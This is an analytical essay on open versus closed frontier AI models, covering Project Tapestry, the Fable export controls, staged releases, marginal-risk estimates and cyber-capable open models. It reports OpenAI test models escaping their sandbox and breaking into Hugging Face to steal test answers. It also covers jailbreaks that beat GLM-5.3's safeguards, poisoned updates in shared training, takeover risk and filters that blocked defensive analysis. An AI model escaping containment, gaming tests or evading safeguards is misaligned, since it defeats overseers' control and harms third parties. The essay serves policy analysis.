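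The result on culture is worse for the project, since local values are one of the main reasons for countries to join. After the project trained a model further on culturally grounded data, the model answered questionnaires differently but behaved much as before. In June the Alliance had said that the project had "already made progress" in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, but progress on a survey now looks like weak evidence of that. The Alliance deserves credit for publishing the failure prominently, and it has made the gap between questionnaire answers and behavior one of three subjects for the next stage.

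Milestone Zero was also very far from a frontier training run. The prototype uses a tiny model meant for quick tests and demonstrations, while Project Tapestry's reference document says that only organisations with budgets above $200 million can take part in centralised frontier training. Larger models also make it harder to exchange weights. The open version of Meta's Muse Spark has 816 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a full copy takes up about 1.6 terabytes and would take more than three and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. Each site would have to send and receive a full copy at every merge, unless the engineers compressed the updates.

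The roadmap calls for a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026, larger runs in the first half of 2027, and a frontier-scale effort from that summer at the earliest, if the money, data and computing power are available. Until then the project will build on another developer's open-weight model, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, a website for technical contributors. If that developer kept its training data private, Tapestry's first models will have the same defect that Annunziata complained about.

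### The Fable suspension

At the New York meeting, Kaushik Bhatta, who handles partnerships for the Alliance, cited the "Fable" suspension as a recent example of why institutions should own their AI infrastructure. The suspension was still in force that day.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that a well-known figure published what he said was a jailbreak for it the next day. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a model with the same underlying abilities and fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including inside the US, from using either model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality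 in real time. By several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos the week before. Switching to another American supplier might not have helped a foreign customer much, because Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

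The episode is strong evidence that a foreign government can cut off a closed model overnight. It is weaker evidence for Tapestry, because a hospital in Kenya or a bank in India could have protected itself by downloading an existing open-weight model. Training together would help with the slower problem of a developer who may stop publishing new versions, as Meta did for a time. Christopher Nguyen, Tapestry's chief architect, wants to make sure participants can't lose what they helped build when somebody changes strategy. If each participant holds the latest base model and the software to continue training it, they would be much better protected than people who only download a model.

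They would still depend on others for chips and on whoever runs the central coordinator. The Alliance is an American organisation whose chairman works for IBM, so a US order could disrupt the coordinator even if it couldn't erase the copies abroad. IBM also stands to gain from the demand for sovereignty. In November it published a design for sovereign AI systems in India with BharatGen and the company NxtGen.

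### Who would set the safeguards

Annunziata has linked shared training to trust as well as independence. In June he said that the knowledge behind AI isn't held by any one organisation, and that the most capable and trusted AI can't be either. Shared control could make a model more trustworthy in some respects. A company or government would find it harder to slip in a political bias if other participants reviewed its updates, and testers in many countries might notice failures that English-speaking testers miss.

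But keeping data private makes inspection harder. Contributors can keep their data on site but are supposed to describe where the data came from, who owns them and what restrictions apply. Outsiders would have to trust those descriptions, much as they now trust a closed developer's. A dishonest participant could also poison its own copy of the model, then send in an update that looks normal on quality tests. The cap on influence would limit the damage but might not prevent it. A model trained on private data would also not be truly open by the standard Annunziata applied in June.

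The design from the Paris workshop lets participants do their own safety work on their own versions of the model. One country could train its model to refuse questions about making pathogens, and another could leave that out. Local control of values makes sense for etiquette or family law, but less so for biological weapons, because people in every other country would bear the consequences of one participant's lax safeguards. The failed cultural tuning didn't involve safety training, but it is a reason not to judge a model's local safeguards by its answers to a questionnaire.

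Two of the project's provisional work groups could produce common rules. One is to decide what evidence participants must produce before they can call a model safe. The other is to define "safety-preservation constraints", which might stop local training from removing protections in the base model. Such constraints could bind members through a contract or a certificate, but they would be much harder to enforce against an outsider who had downloaded the weights.

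The launch statement, the Paris report and the list of work groups don't say who could refuse to release a base model, or what test result would justify a refusal. The planned board is the obvious body to decide, but its members would be the organisations that had paid for the training and wanted to use the model. The board would therefore need a rule agreed in advance, and preferably testers who are independent of the contributors.

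Even a board with a clear veto would have less control over the weights than a closed developer has, because every site needs a full copy of the base model to train it. If the final tests revealed a dangerous ability, dozens of institutions under different governments would already hold weights at or close to the finished version. The board could decline to publish them, but it would then have to rely on every institution to keep its copy secure and not to use it.

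## The case for keeping the strongest models closed, and the evidence

People who want the strongest models to stay closed worry most that nobody can take back a copy, a problem Tapestry's board would also face. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, summarizes their reasoning in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer that publishes its weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban customers, strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model, and others can usually remove the safety training that remains. Safeguards barely slowed AISI's tests of recent open models.

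People also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites research showing that well-meaning users can damage a model's safety training while adapting the model to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

Monitoring may also deter attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals who used closed models risked revealing their methods and targets, and that this risk helped limit their use of AI agents. He thinks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, removed that risk. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how many attackers monitoring deterred.

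The case for keeping models closed applies only to the strongest ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. IBM's Granite models would probably be too weak to need them, so his disagreement with Annunziata is mostly about a small number of the most capable models.

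### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied this reasoning in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) from start to finish without human help. According to WaveSpeedAI, Anthropic said it didn't plan to make the model generally available, though it hoped eventually to offer models of that class safely. Meanwhile, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their own systems and widely used open-source software first. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that more than 40 companies took part and that Anthropic gave them $100 million in usage credits.

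*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), says that more than 10,000 vulnerabilities were found. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, so Mozilla's figures, which count fixes, are more informative. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

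The head start lasted about five months. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, and then published the weights. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran these tests on a competitor's product, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.3 and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

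Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that, as Epoch AI notes, its launch caused no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model whose use OpenAI could monitor, so its launch is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had published the weights.

Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, object that a for-profit company should not make such decisions for a democratic society. This is a good argument for public oversight of Anthropic but a weak one for publishing Mythos, since that would also be one company's decision and could not be reversed.

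### Releasing models in stages

CFG proposes tiers of release, including options between a closed service and a public download. Developers would publish weights only when they had credible evidence that the risks were manageable, and public testing institutes would help set the thresholds. CFG complained in 2025 that the existing tests were voluntary and differed between companies, so one developer could withhold a model as too dangerous while another published something equally capable.

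Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open-weight models itself, supports a similar approach. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) suggests that a developer start with monitored access, retraining on the developer's own machines, or access for vetted defenders, then widen access as the evidence allows. A model too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable once defenders have repaired the weaknesses it could exploit.

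A developer can reverse every stage of a release except the last, publishing the weights. Before that stage, it therefore needs evidence about what people could do with the model after further training and with better tools. This is harder to get than evidence about the model in its current form.

Z.ai used a staged release for GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on the safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Anthropic's later results suggest that two weeks was not enough, or that Z.ai was unwilling to wait for safeguards that worked.

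Government rules could prevent this, but only if they covered open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and apparently leaves out open ones. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, and would need China's agreement.

### Does outside scrutiny work for weights?

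Thomas compared open models to open-source software, but nobody can repair weights line by line or make criminals update their copies. AI has also weakened the security argument for open-source software itself. Open-source projects often publish corrected code before users receive the update, and the correction shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to turn such corrections into working exploits for six releases of Firefox. Each cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Publishing code still lets more people find flaws, but projects now need to deliver fixes much faster.

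Access to weights helps research, and AISI relies on it for some of its safety work. It is less clear that researchers need the strongest models for this. One reader of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, objected that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with ones of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The author replied that people did use 70-billion-parameter models and would probably move to larger ones, but accepted that open weights would be much less valuable for safety if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

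In July 2026, for example, OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved in a serious security incident. The groups planned to publish their findings and the terms of their access. They could examine the models more closely than customers can, but OpenAI chose them, whereas anyone can study Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without permission.

### How much risk does a release add?

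The Alliance answered fears of misuse by appealing to marginal risk, the risk that open models add, but didn't measure it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst identifies a specific threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then presents evidence of what the open model adds, assesses how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse at the time had skipped some of these steps, so they couldn't show how much risk open models added.

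OpenAI made a more serious attempt to estimate the risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers imitated a capable attacker by making the model as dangerous as they could. They trained it on biological threat creation tasks with web browsing, and on hacking competitions. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biological risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to biological capabilities.

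That test addressed the right question, because it measured what the model could do with its safeguards removed. But gpt-oss was well behind the best models even then, and the result can't be applied to the much stronger open models of 2026.

Thinking Machines followed a similar procedure for its Inkling models in 2026. It ran its own tests, commissioned four outside organisations, and retrained the models to look for worst-case abilities. It concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but the baseline rises each time somebody publishes a stronger model. If ten releases in a row each added 7% to some measure of harm, they would nearly double it. Thinking Machines recognised part of this problem, and said it was not enough to show that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous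 capabilities.

Developers may be able to reduce the risk during training. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks, and resisted attempts to retrain them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material. Refusal training is much easier to undo. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering is also less promising against cyberattacks, because the programming skills they require also make a model useful for ordinary software work.

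#### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers open models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use biological weapons. It estimates that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability.

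"In expectation" means averaged over everything that might happen. In most years the number of deaths would be far lower, and nearly all of the total comes from a small chance of a terrible pandemic. The essay puts the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

A figure of 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics to be much worse than COVID-19. The author expects a few extreme events to cause much of the harm, and worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others.

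The probability is a judgement that depends mostly on how many moderately competent people would attempt such an attack. One reader argued that terrorists have long had easier ways to kill many people and have rarely used them. The author agreed that there are few potential attackers, but thought it hard to rule out a small number of attempts. Another reader thought 0.1% was too low.

The author still concluded that the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths, mainly because of the risk of losing control of AI. The author put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thought open models would reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. On this view, even a small reduction is worth a great deal. Without that reduction, the author thought release would do more harm than good, since the deaths would cost $100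 billion to $1 trillion a year.

The essay's author would not campaign for releasing such models, calling it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but would not campaign against it either. But the author expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help.

Anyone who thinks a takeover unlikely should find this case for release much weaker. Annunziata said on IBM's podcast that people should worry only "a little bit" about a model that resisted being replaced, so he can't easily use the essay's main argument for openness.

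### Attackers, defenders and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the world's open models. It got in through a malicious data set, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, which its staff wanted to analyse with AI.

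Hugging Face first tried leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

The attacker turned out to be a set of OpenAI's closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated the test from the internet, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

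This is good evidence for Annunziata's claim that closed models aren't automatically safe. A company can keep a model's weights secret and still lose control of what the model does. But OpenAI was then able to deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict access to it. If the model had been public, shutting down OpenAI's copy would have achieved very little.

The case for open defensive tools is also narrower than some accounts suggest. Defense One's *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* reports that Nvidia, in announcing the Open Secure AI Alliance, said Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to contain the breach. Hugging Face itself, however, credited the model with analysing the attack. An open model some months behind the best closed ones was good enough for that job, so the episode doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the strongest models. Hugging Face also said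 its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that places fewer restrictions on vetted defenders. If it had done so earlier, it might have prevented the lockout, though Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to a supplier. A small company is less likely to have such an arrangement in place before an attack.

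Nvidia launched its alliance on 27 July, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The 37 initial members included IBM and Red Hat, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They want policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". According to Tom's Hardware, the alliance also accepts that defenders need closed frontier models. Several founders, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, had already joined Glasswing.

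Membership is a poor guide to who cares about security, since IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founding members of an earlier group, the Coalition for Secure AI, according to Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024). Commercial interests explain some of the split. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because more models mean more demand for its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out.

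Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a defence which stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox test supports Papadatos's argument, since the exploits were ready before users had the fix.

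Blanco, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence of safety because attackers can run an open model without anyone seeing. Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it until OpenAI investigated and came forward.

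### A lead of a few months

Closed models are still the strongest. In October 2026 they held the top eight places on a leading ranking, according to *MIT Technology Review* (cited in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Estimates of their lead depend on what researchers measure.

| Measurement | How far open models trail |
| --- | --- |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks, mid-2026 | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
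| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for novices to problems for experts. In its main simulated attack, a model had to complete 32 steps through a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the results don't show how often such attacks would succeed against a well-protected company, but they do allow a comparison between models. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and concluded that it had since narrowed.

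GLM-5.3 came out in August, after those tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag would put it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's exploit test put GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview much closer together. Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

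A lag of only a few months is good news for most of Annunziata's audience. A company that summarises documents or writes routine software can usually manage with the best model from a few months earlier, and running its own copy gives it privacy and independence. Open models are also cheaper, which benefits criminals as well as companies. One long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

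The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Glasswing shows that they can use it well when the model that finds a flaw can also help repair it. The lag also limits what one cautious company can achieve, since Anthropic's restraint did not stop Z.ai from publishing a strong hacking model that summer. If every developer published its strongest model immediately, attackers would get it on the same day as defenders.

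Delaying a model's release by a few months would help much less against a biological attack. Just Security notes that Glasswing's approach is unusually well suited to cyber risks and that other dangers may need different responses. Amodei fears that a capable model might help someone to weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Withholding such a model for five months would delay the danger but leave too little time to prepare for it.
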